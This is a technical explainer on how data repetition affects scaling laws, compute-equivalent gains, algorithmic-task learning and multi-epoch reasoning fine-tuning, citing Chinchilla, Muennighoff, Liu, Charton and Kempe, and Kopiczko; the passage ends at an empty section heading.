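# Whether compute-efficiency and scaling-law trends hold when training data is reused

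## Model size, unique data, epochs and compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from its size and the amounts of data and computation used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that for language models this relation stays regular over many orders of magnitude, and developers now use these formulas to plan training runs they can afford to do only once. Other research estimates efficiency trends, meaning how fast the computation needed for a fixed result has fallen as methods improved.

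Scaling laws and compute-efficiency estimates usually count training data as a single number, which doesn't show how much of the data is repeated. A training run that processes 100 billion words may go through 100 billion unique words once or 10 billion unique words ten times. The difference matters more each year because, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) note in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, training compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text. Developers respond by training on the same text repeatedly.

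### The quantities

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (N). It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan and colleagues used a web corpus of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, so a token was on average about 0.7 of an English word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

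The standard score for a model is its loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2.53 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 8 percent. The relevant loss is the one on held-out text, which the model did not train on.

One full pass over the training set is an epoch. Three further symbols keep fresh and repeated text apart, following Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Unique data (U) is the number of different tokens in the training set. Repetitions (R) are the epochs beyond the first, so a single pass has R = 0. The total number of tokens seen is then

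D = U(1 + R).

### The Chinchilla law and the cost of a run

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The formula is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model built to test the paper's conclusions. E is a floor on the loss, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong about the next word. A/N^α is the penalty for a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the penalty for too little training, and it shrinks as D grows.

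The coefficients need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the original coefficients fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors where it should have summed them, so the fitting routine stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the exponents. The corrected values are

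L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Correcting the coefficients lowers the law's estimate of the compute-optimal ratio at Chinchilla's scale from about 70 training tokens per parameter to about 20. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla at that ratio, and their two other methods also supported it.

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that a run performs. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many. That makes six, hence the rule

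C ≈ 6ND.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a detailed count for models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10 percent. For a given budget C, the law and the rule together determine the compute-optimal split, which is the combination of N and D with the lowest predicted loss.

Take a model with 1 billion parameters that sees 20 billion tokens, close to the compute-optimal amount. The cost is 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. In the corrected law the model-size term comes to 0.357 nats and the data term to 0.356, and with the floor the predicted loss is 2.53. There are many ways to see 20 billion tokens, however:

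| Unique tokens (U) | Epochs | Repetitions (R) | Tokens seen (D) | Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss | Predicted loss after the first epoch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 1 | 0 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 5 billion | 4 | 3 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | 2.76 |
| 1.25 billion | 16 | 15 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | 3.16 |

The three runs use the same amount of compute, and the law predicts the same loss for each. The last column gives the predicted loss if the model learned nothing after the first pass. For the sixteen-epoch run, the two predictions differ by more than 0.6 nats, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

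### What the D in the law stands for

The Chinchilla scaling law does not account for repetition because repetition hardly varied across the runs used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues state that all the runs in their analysis used less than one epoch of data, and they left the multi-epoch case to future work. The one-epoch limit holds for the corpus as a whole, but not quite for every part. Chinchilla itself, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, went through its Wikipedia portion 3.4 times and its largest web portion 1.24 times. At the same sampling rate, the longest run in the fit, at 500 billion tokens, would have gone through Wikipedia about 1.2 times, though Wikipedia supplied only one or two percent of the mix.

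In a single pass over the data, the number of updates to the model grows together with the number of different sentences behind those updates. Hoffmann's team attributes the data term, B/D^β, to both training for finitely many steps and having only a sample of the language. A second epoch adds updates but no new sentences, and B/D^β doesn't separate the benefit of more updates from the benefit of more sentences. Kaplan and colleagues had kept the two in separate formulas, one for dataset size, with training stopped once the test loss no longer improved, and another for the number of training steps when data is plentiful.

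A second epoch also brings a risk of overfitting. While every batch is new, training loss is a fair estimate of loss on unseen text, and Hoffmann's team used it that way. Once sentences recur, the model can lower its training loss by fitting details that do not help it with other text. When this happens, training loss keeps falling while held-out loss falls more slowly, stalls or rises. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore measured held-out loss in their repetition experiments, and they caution that there is "no guarantee" that Chinchilla's predictions hold for repeated data.

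Weight decay is a common defense against overfitting. At each step the optimizer also shrinks the model's weights by a small fraction, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep enlarging it. Lovelace and colleagues trained the same grid of models with standard weight decay and with weight decay ten times stronger. On a single pass the stronger setting gave a higher loss at every compute budget, but it cut their fitted coefficient for overfitting by about 70 percent. A setting tuned on single-pass runs can therefore be wrong for a run with many epochs, and a comparison that leaves it unchanged may overstate the harm from repetition.

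### Turning a loss into an amount of compute

Few people have a feel for whether 0.02 nats is a lot. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common currency for such differences, the compute-equivalent gain. They devised it for improvements made after the main training run, but it works for any change of method:

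1. Train a model by the reference method with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance with the new method at the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the reference method would need to match the new result.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that the new method does as well as the reference would with five times the compute. A gain below 1 means that the reference would do as well with less compute. Step 3 requires a scaling curve for the reference method, and the result depends heavily on the shape of that curve.

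Suppose the run above with 5 billion unique tokens and four epochs ended at a loss of 2.55 nats (an invented figure), compared with 2.53 for fresh data. The reference curve is the corrected Chinchilla law, with model size and fresh tokens growing together at 20 tokens per parameter. Reaching a loss of 2.55 on that curve takes about 1.03 × 10^20 FLOPs. The run used 1.2 × 10^20, so its compute-equivalent gain is 0.86. Repeating the data raised the loss by less than 1 percent, which is equivalent to losing 14 percent of the compute.

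This is because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under equal scaling, N and D each grow as the square root of C, which halves their exponents, so the part of the loss above the floor, L − E, falls only as about C^(−0.18). Doubling the compute lowers the loss from 2.53 to 2.45, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss to 2.29. For small changes, the percentage change in compute is the percentage change in L − E divided by 0.18, or about five and a half times as large.

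Real measurements show the same magnification. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models on streams in which a tenth of the tokens came from repeated documents, and fitted a reference curve to runs without repetition:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10^5 × C^(−0.317).

Solving the fitted curve for compute, C, converts any loss into an amount of compute. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, the most harmful repeat count gave a gain of 0.67, so a third of the compute was wasted. On the fitted curve, this corresponds to an increase in loss of roughly 0.08 nats, or under 3 percent.

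Errors grow by the same factor as effects, so a 1 percent error in the distance to the floor shifts the gain by about 3 percent. The curve also has three free coefficients and was fitted to six runs, so Chudnovsky and colleagues treat their gains as point estimates and put more trust in the overall pattern. Errors are also magnified in the conversion to effective data, the amount of fresh data that would have given the same loss. In the example with 20 billion tokens, an error of 0.01 nats moves the effective data by about 1.5 billion tokens. Chai and Xiong (2026) ran into this problem when they inverted a fitted law in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, so they read effective data off measured single-epoch curves instead.

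The efficiency gain can also differ between compute budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, so any single multiplier is its value at one budget. Most published efficiency trends are estimates of such multipliers over time.

### Compute to a target, and predictions from a trend

To test whether reuse changes the compute needed to reach a given result, an experimenter fixes the model and the target, varies the amount of unique data, U, and measures the compute used to reach the target. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, measure it as the total number of training examples processed, including repeats, which is proportional to FLOPs for a fixed model. They call it a "small-vs-large gap" when a smaller, repeated dataset reaches the target with less compute than a larger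 one. In these cases, the compute-equivalent gain of reuse over fresh data is above 1. If the Chinchilla law held exactly under repetition, the gain would always be 1, because U does not appear in the formula.

Chai and Xiong compare each repeated run with a single epoch on the same data and with a run on fresh data at equal compute. The invented run's loss of 2.55 nats is much better than the 2.76 from a single pass over its 5 billion tokens, but slightly worse than the 2.53 from 20 billion fresh tokens. The first comparison is the relevant one for a developer who has no more text and can only decide whether to keep training, while a developer deciding whether to pay for more text needs the second.

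Even where reusing data does little harm, as Muennighoff and colleagues found for up to four epochs of ordinary text, a scaling law that ignores the ratio of unique to total tokens can mispredict loss at other ratios. If a law is fitted only to four-epoch runs, and their effective data is always 86 percent of D, the true data term is B/(0.86D)^β, or 1.06 × B/D^β. The fitted B is then 6 percent too large, yet the law matches every run perfectly. The error appears only when someone applies the formula at a different ratio. The predicted loss is too high for single-pass runs, and too low for sixteen-epoch runs if late passes add less than early ones.

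Lovelace and colleagues tested whether the Chinchilla formula still predicts loss when training data is repeated. They fitted it to the 29 single-epoch runs that Muennighoff's team had published, where it accounted for 98.9 percent of the variation in loss. On the multi-epoch runs from the same collection, the same formula accounted for 79.5 percent. In their own experiments, the formula predicted too low a loss, and the error grew with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its unique data.

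Extrapolations can also fail without repetition. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla law describes Hoffmann's own runs well when fitted to all of them, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. Those runs reused almost no data. When a forecast fails for a large run on repeated data, the cause may therefore be the repetition or the gap in compute, and distinguishing them requires a single-pass run with the same model size and compute.

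## Algorithmic tasks learned with less compute from small repeated datasets

On ordinary text, a repeated token is at best worth about as much as a fresh one. But on several artificial tasks, with the model and compute held fixed, a network learns more from a small set of examples repeated many times than from a steady supply of new ones. A computer can generate unlimited examples of these tasks, so the repetition isn't needed to make up for scarce data. Charton and Kempe (2024) reported this effect on three mathematical problems in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, and Liu and colleagues later looked for its cause.

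### The tasks and the measure of compute

Liu and colleagues use four tasks whose difficulty they can adjust:

- In sparse parity, the input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to find out which k bits matter. In (20,6)-parity there are 20 bits and six matter. Flipping any one of the six flips the label, and knowing only five of them gives no information about it.
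- In a single-index model, the input is a list of d random numbers. The label depends only on one weighted sum of them, z, passed through a fixed curve such as z³ − 3z. The network has to find the weights in the sum.
- In in-context linear regression, each example is a sequence of 15 input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, and then a new input. The rule changes with every sequence, so the model has to learn how to infer a rule from the pairs.
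- In modular addition, the model adds two integers and gives the remainder after division by a prime number.

The models are small, mostly two-layer Transformers or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with two layers of weights and 64 units between them. Compute is measured as the number of examples processed, which is the batch size (the number of examples per step) times the number of steps. Full-batch training uses the whole dataset at each step, mini-batch training uses a small random part of it, usually 32 or 128 examples, and online training draws new examples for every batch.

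### The hundredfold saving on sparse parity

The full dataset for (20,6)-parity contains all 2^20 (1,048,576) possible 20-bit strings. Liu and colleagues drew 2^14 (16,384) of these at random and trained the same MLP on the sample and on the full dataset, using full-batch steps. The MLP converged in 1,500 steps on the sample but needed more than 2,000 on the full dataset. They reported a 100x saving in compute.

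Most of that factor comes from using less compute per step. The small run processed about 25 million examples (1,500 steps × 16,384 examples). The large run had processed 2.1 billion at 2,000 steps, or 85 times as many, and the ratio reaches 100 if it took about 2,350 steps. A step on the full set takes 64 times as much compute as a step on the small one. The remaining factor, between 1.3 and 1.6, comes from needing fewer steps.

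The factor of 64 depends on processing a million examples before every update, which few practitioners would do. A mini-batch of 128 takes the same compute whether it comes from a small dataset or a large one. Training on the small set still takes less compute with mini-batches, and the mini-batch runs are better evidence that reuse itself saves compute. Each full-batch step is one epoch, so the small-set run in that setting made fewer passes over its data than the large-set run did. Extra repetition of each example therefore can't explain why it was faster.

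A small training set can also lead to overfitting, and for the single-index model it speeds up early training but gives a worse final loss. Liu and colleagues therefore often enlarge the training set in phases. Their schedule for parity on Transformers has six phases. The first uses 0.1 percent of the examples that an online run would use, repeated for 100 epochs, and the last uses 10 percent for four epochs. The phased run processes exactly as many examples as the online run, so it uses the same compute, but it needs only a tenth of the unique data and learns much faster.

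### The earlier finding and two-set training

Charton and Kempe trained Transformers of 22 to 35 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers, multiply two integers modulo 67, and compute the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix. They fixed the total number of examples processed (the training budget) and varied the number of distinct examples (the data budget).

For the GCD task, the score is the number of divisors from 1 to 100 that a model predicts correctly. After a billion examples, models trained on 25 million distinct pairs, each used about 42 times, scored 62 on average. Models with 100 million distinct pairs scored 37, and models that saw only new pairs scored 27. Models with 5 million distinct pairs reached a score of 36 after 150 million examples. Models that saw only new pairs had not reached that score after a billion, so by a rough estimate the compute-equivalent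 gain for this target is more than 6.

The best dataset size grew with the training budget. Datasets of 1 and 5 million examples did best when models were trained on 30 million examples in total, counting repeats. The best size was 10 million for budgets of 150 to 300 million, and 25 million for budgets of 450 million or more. Models trained on smaller datasets learned faster at first and then overfitted.

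Modular multiplication shows a sharper pattern, because models either learn it in sudden jumps or stay near chance. Charton and Kempe report these results for a budget of 600 million examples:

| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy | Models reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
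| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | about 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

When the training budget was raised to 2 billion examples, five of the 19 models trained on 100 million distinct examples learned the task, and still none of those with unlimited data did. The eigenvalue results are weaker. For 10 × 10 matrices, four of the 30 models trained on limited datasets succeeded, compared with none of the five trained on fresh data. Even if models trained on fresh data had the same success rate, all five would fail about half the time.

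Charton and Kempe also found a way for models to learn as fast as they do on a small set, without overfitting. In two-set training, they pick S examples at random and draw each training example from this small set with probability p, and otherwise from the rest of the data. On the GCD task with unlimited data, they set S to 50,000 and p to 0.25. Over 600 million training examples, each member of the small set appears about 3,000 times, and three quarters of the training is on new pairs. The average score rose from 25 to 67. On modular multiplication with unlimited data, two-set training raised the share of models that fully learned the task from zero to 58 percent.

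The speedup can be temporary. Kotha (2024), in *Lower Diversity Accelerates Convergence for Regression*, trained a 22-million-parameter Transformer on in-context linear regression, limiting the number of hidden rules but keeping the inputs and noise fresh. With an intermediate number of rules, the model reached the general solution much faster than with unlimited rules, but later lost it as it specialized in the rules it had seen. With only 32 rules, the model never reached the general solution, and with 4,096 it showed no speedup. Kotha had no explanation for the effect.

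### How a small sample can speed up learning

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the relative growth of a network's layers. In a two-layer network, the first layer turns the input into features and the output layer combines the features into a prediction. Every update to the first layer scales with the size of the output weights. Standard initialization makes the output weights small, so the first layer learns slowly until they grow.

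The derivation is for a single unit that learns the product of two bits, y = x₁x₂. The unit predicts ½a(w·x)², where w is a vector of d input weights with norm 1 and a is the output weight.

1. At the start w points in a random direction and a is close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√m, where m stands for the width of the network.
2. Each step changes a in proportion to the average of y(w·x)² over the training set. Over all possible inputs this average is 2w₁w₂. The entries of a random w are about 1/√d in size, so the average is only about 1/d.
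3. On a random sample of U examples, the average misses its true value by about U^(−1/2). This is the sampling bias. It exceeds 1/d whenever U is below d². With d = 100 and U = 400 it is about 0.05, against a true signal of about 0.01.
4. The same sample returns at every step, so the bias keeps pushing a in the same direction. On new samples the errors would mostly cancel.
5. Every update to w is proportional to a. Once a is larger, w turns faster toward the two bits that matter.

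The bias contains no information about which bits matter, and it helps only by making a grow.

Theorem 1 in the paper covers training in two phases. The first uses U examples (N in the paper's notation) until the value of *a* reaches a threshold of about (Ud)^(−1/4), and the second uses all possible inputs. The number of steps is about √U times the threshold in the first phase and about log(d/ε) divided by the threshold in the second, where ε sets the allowed error. The total is about (Ud)^(1/4) steps, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100, cutting U from 10,000 to 400 lowers (Ud)^(1/4) from about 32 to 14.

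The theorem holds only for one quadratic unit, two relevant bits and a loss equal to minus the label times the prediction. The width m must exceed d, U must lie between d and d², and the result holds only with some fixed positive probability over the random initialization. The 100x experiment is outside these conditions because it uses six relevant bits, a different type of unit, and 16,384 examples, well above the limit of d² = 400. However, the sampling bias does not depend on the number of relevant bits, while the true signal at initialization weakens as that number rises, so the bias can dominate at larger sample sizes on harder parities.

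The theorem also doesn't prove that a small sample beats the full data. For training on all inputs from the start, Liu and colleagues give a bound of about √m steps, which is worse than the two-phase bound when m is much larger than d². But this is only an upper limit, which they note they could probably improve, and their own lemmas are enough to do so. On the full data, a still grows by about 1/d per step and reaches about t/d after t steps. The direction w converges once the sum of these values, about t²/(2d), reaches the order of log d. That takes about √(d log d) steps at any width, while the two-phase bound is never below √d. The theorem explains how a small sample helps the output layer grow, but only the experiments show that whole runs finish sooner.

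### Tests of the explanation

If the bias only makes the output layer grow, the labels in the first phase should hardly matter. Liu and colleagues trained MLPs on a small set with random labels, then switched to the large set with true labels. These models learned parity faster than models trained only on the large set. How much the output layer grew relative to the first layer depended on the size of the set, not on whether its labels were true. A Transformer learning modular addition also benefited, even though it spent a fifth of its training on shuffled labels. These results are the strongest evidence for the explanation, because random labels carry no information about the task.

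In a second test, Liu and colleagues set the balance between layers directly. For (20,6)-parity, they tried a large grid of initial scales on an MLP with two hidden layers. Shrinking the first layer and enlarging the others completely closed the gap between training on 2^14 and 2^20 examples. Using a much larger learning rate for the first layer also greatly reduced the gap. μP, a published recipe for layer scales, closed it for parity in networks at least 64 units wide but not for the single-index model. A single adjustable factor that divides the first layer's initial weights and multiplies the second's closed it for both tasks, and its best value stayed the same across widths. AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, also removed the gap in MLPs.

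Transformers fit the account less well, since all of those experiments used AdamW and still showed a gap. The most useful changes were to the query and key weights, which determine the attention scores. On parity, online training worked best when these weights started at eight times their usual size, which makes the attention scores 64 times larger. Training on a small set for 100 epochs worked best at twice the usual size, and the six-phase schedule gained nothing from rescaling. Such changes narrowed the gap but did not always close it. Normalizing the queries and keys, a common practice in large models, nearly closed the gap for parity and the single-index model, but it slowed learning on the other two tasks and worsened overfitting on repeated data.

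*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related process that is specific to attention. A new Transformer spreads its attention evenly over all T tokens in a sequence, so the one token that matters contributes only 1/T of the signal. The weights that process this token must learn something before training shifts attention toward it. In the paper's simplified model, the loss stays flat for a time proportional to T√d. If the same token fills the important position in a fraction p of sequences, the flat period shortens by a factor of √(p²d + (1−p)²), or about 1.8 for d = 64 and p = 0.2. In Transformers trained on a recall task, the ability appeared up to twice as fast with this kind of repetition, and up to four times as fast when the relevant item was repeated within a sequence. The advantage fades with longer training, and with too much repetition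 the model learns shortcuts that fail on other data.

Charton and Kempe found that hand-picking the repeated examples gave little or no improvement over choosing them at random. That fits the sampling-bias account, because any small random set has a bias. They also found that two-set training failed when each mini-batch came entirely from the small set or entirely from the rest. This is harder to explain, because a quarter of the steps would still have used the small set, and on the layer-growth account those steps should have helped.

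### Whether the gap is an efficiency gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a small dataset depends heavily on the reference run. Liu and colleagues tuned the overall learning rate separately for each setup, in increments of at most 20 percent, but left the layers' initial scales at software defaults. A small repeated set saves steps compared with runs that use those defaults, but on parity in MLPs it saves none compared with a run whose layer scales are also tuned. The part of the 100x gain that remains comes from the compute that the reference run spends on full-batch steps over a million examples.

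In those cases, the gap mostly measures how poorly the default settings suit the task. Small-set training can still be useful because it worked across a much wider range of scales, which spares the developer a search. But the gains from better initialization and data reuse overlap, so an estimate of algorithmic progress that multiplied them would count the same compute saving twice.

The same doubt applies to the earlier results, because Charton and Kempe used one learning rate, 10^(−5), throughout their main experiments. They found similar results with other optimizers, but a better-tuned model might learn more from fresh data than theirs did.

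### Rival explanations

Before this work, the main theory of why reuse helps was about what information a training step can extract. A correlational query gives the average of the label times some function of the input. A general statistical query can average any function of the input and label, including one that uses powers of the label. One step on fresh data with the usual squared loss gives only correlational information.

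Reusing examples can reduce the number needed to learn a single-index model such as y = z³ − 3z. The average of yz is zero, so the direction that determines y cannot be found by correlating y with the input x, but it can be found using y³, because the average of y³z is 324. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko et al., 2024) shows how a second step on the same example introduces such terms. The first step adds a multiple of yx to the weights. When the same x returns, the network's response to it already depends on y, so the second update contains y times a nonlinear function of y. The paper proves that with reused batches, a two-layer network can learn any polynomial single-index model from close to d examples, where d is the input dimension. The known requirement for ordinary one-pass training on this cubic is about d².

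*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) had shown the effect in simulations with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. For the cubic, two steps on the same batch found part of the hidden direction, while steps on fresh batches found none of it. Curves that are symmetric around zero stay hard to learn even with reuse, because replacing z with −z leaves their labels unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with z.

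Liu and colleagues accept this mechanism but find that it can't account for the whole gap. In full-batch training, every step also reuses the large dataset, so both runs can use general queries, yet training on the small dataset still takes less compute. General queries also offer no advantage on parity, because the label is always +1 or −1, so any function of it is a rescaled and shifted copy of the label. They offer no advantage on modular addition either.

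In some theoretical results, reusing data saves data but not compute. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies a single-index model with a quadratic curve, for which one-pass training needs about d log d examples. Full-batch training succeeds with about d examples but takes about log d steps, so it processes on the order of d log d examples in total, the same as one-pass training.

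Another explanation is that small datasets reduce the random variation between batches, which is known to speed up convergence. Kotha and co-authors had proposed this for sparse parity and in-context regression. Liu and colleagues again point to the full-batch runs, which have no such variation because every step uses the same data.

The last rival explanation relies only on bias in the inputs, since some bits in a small sample are +1 slightly more often than −1. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) proves that a random shift in the average input makes hard single-index models about as easy to learn as linear functions, and that it also helps with sparse functions of bits. But those shifts are large, while the accidental shift in a sample of U examples is about U^(−1/2). For a parity of k bits,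 its useful signal is at most about U^(−k/2). With 2^14 examples and six bits, that limit is about 2 × 10^(−13), compared with a sampling bias of about 0.008 in the layer-growth account.

Two experiments support this objection. Liu and colleagues balanced the small parity dataset so that every bit averaged zero, and it kept its advantage. They also gave online data the accidental shifts found in small samples. To match the speed of the real 16,384-example set, they needed the shifts of a 32-example sample, which is far too small to learn the task from.

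### Where the gap shrinks or disappears

Liu and colleagues found that the gap widens with depth, in both MLPs and Transformers, and narrows with width. They suggest that very wide networks under standard initialization barely change their features during training, which leaves less for a small dataset to speed up. Large language models are deeper and wider than these networks, so the experiments don't show whether the gap would grow or shrink at that scale.

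The gap is larger for harder tasks. It was wider for single-index models with 80 inputs than with 40, and for (20,6)-parity than for (10,6)-parity. Ordinary linear regression, where the model directly fits the weights of one fixed rule, has no gap. Several passes over the data can reduce the number of examples needed there, but no known result shows a saving in steps or compute. Liu and colleagues suspect that the effect occurs only when training has to get past a flat or misleading stretch of the loss.

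Liu and colleagues do not expect the compute savings from repeating small datasets to appear directly in most web text, which already contains many duplicates and near-duplicates and lacks the clear structure of algorithmic tasks. Charton and Kempe likewise suggest that language models already get some of the benefit during pretraining from copied passages and functions. Liu and colleagues see more promise in structured material such as formal reasoning, and cite a fine-tuning result on mathematics and code as support.

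## Repeating few examples when fine-tuning for reasoning

The fine-tuning result that Liu and colleagues cite comes from full-size language models. After pretraining a model on general text, developers usually train it further on worked examples, each with a problem, a long chain of reasoning and a final answer. During this supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the solution count toward the loss.

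Fine-tuning for reasoning differs from pretraining in three ways. First, the model has already been trained on a lot of mathematics and science, so the example solutions may mostly teach it to apply what it learned. Second, good solutions are expensive to produce, because experts or a stronger model must write them and someone must filter out the bad ones. Third, the datasets can be tiny, so trying more epochs takes little compute. Two well-known recipes, s1 and LIMO, use a thousand solutions or fewer, for 5 and 15 epochs respectively.

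### Fewer solutions, more epochs

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared repeated examples with fresh ones at equal compute in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained the base versions of Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on solutions covering mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation. Dataset sizes ranged from 200 to 51,200 examples, doubling at each step, and training ran for 1 to 256 epochs. Each update used one example, and no run exceeded 51,200 updates. Runs with the same number of updates used about the same compute, since the smaller datasets were random subsets of the larger ones.

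The tests were AIME 2024 and 2025, two mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent after 51,200 updates. The figures in parentheses are token accuracy, the percentage of training tokens that matched the model's top prediction.

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
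| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

Kopiczko and colleagues found that gains diminish at around 32 to 64 epochs. They propose using token accuracy to decide when to stop, because more epochs no longer help once the model has memorized its training set. This works for Olmo3-7B, whose score barely changes after 16 epochs, but it would stop Qwen3-4B too late. Qwen3-4B scored highest at 96 percent token accuracy and had lost six points by the time it reached 100 percent.

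Choosing runs by held-out loss would have favored fewer epochs, because the loss rose with the number of epochs while Olmo3-7B's test scores improved. The loss measures how well a model predicts someone else's solutions, whereas the test scores depend only on the answers the model reaches in solutions it writes itself. A scaling law for loss would therefore rank many of these runs in the wrong order.

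A further experiment allows a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from repetition. Olmo3-7B was trained on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B. A single pass over 25,600 solutions gave an average score of 13.3 percent. With a quarter of the compute, two epochs on 3,200 solutions gave 17.3 percent, and 16 epochs on 400 gave 26.1 percent. By this estimate, a single pass would need more than four times the compute to match either of the higher scores.

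### What the extra epochs teach

Much of the improvement comes from the model learning to finish its responses within the 30,000-token limit, since an unfinished response has no final answer and counts as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished only 24 percent of its responses after one epoch, compared with about 89 percent after 32 epochs.

Kopiczko and colleagues report completion and accuracy separately for GPQA. The one-epoch model finished 244 of 792 responses and got 43.0 percent of those right. The 16-epoch model finished 781 and got 40.6 percent of those right. If the one-epoch model had finished as many responses with the same accuracy, it would have scored slightly higher than the 16-epoch model. The questions it did finish may have been easier, so the similar accuracies don't establish that the models are equally able. But these results give no sign that repetition improved the reasoning itself.

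Whether the solutions were correct did not matter much either. After 16 epochs of training, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0 percent on AIME 2024 with solutions whose final answers were wrong and 37.3 percent with correct ones. On GPQA, the scores were 29.3 and 23.4 percent. The wrong solutions may come from harder problems, which could make them more instructive. Still, if the model were acquiring mathematical knowledge from its examples, wrong examples should lower its scores. Kopiczko and colleagues lean toward the view that repetition brings out abilities the model already has, though they leave the mechanism open. Nobody has tested whether the sampling bias that Liu's team found in small networks contributes.

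Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more support for this view in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7 to 41.7 percent. Countdown involves almost none of the mathematics that AIME tests, so the model probably learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking.

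### Whether the large dataset had a fair chance

For each model, Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the learning rate on the single pass over 51,200 examples and used that rate for every run, which if anything favored the large dataset. But the cap on updates meant that the large dataset never got a second epoch. The experiment therefore shows that one pass is a poor use of this compute, but not that 400 examples are better than 51,200 when there is enough compute to repeat both.

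Ren and colleagues ran part of the missing comparison on Qwen3-14B:

| Distinct solutions | Epochs | Examples processed | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 1 | 20,480 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 2,560 | 8 | 20,480 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,480 | 8 | 163,840 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

At equal compute, repeating the smaller dataset again gives better results than training on the larger one for fewer epochs. When both datasets are used for eight epochs, the larger one gives better results but takes eight times the compute. Kopiczko's results also show that more solutions help if the model sees each one often enough. After 16 epochs on Qwen3-8B's solutions, Olmo3-7B scored 26.1 percent when trained on 400 of them and 35.5 percent when trained on 1,600.

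The advantage also depends on the kind of data. In *Zipping the Thought* (2026), training for 64 epochs on 6,000 shortened solutions beat a single epoch on the same solutions when they were in one format, but did worse when they were in another. For more ordinary tasks, such as customer support, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends about two epochs and then fresh examples, because held-out loss rises after that. Scores on the trained task held up as the loss rose, but other abilities declined. Between two and eight epochs on support data, Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.73 to 0.34.

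### Costs that appear in later training

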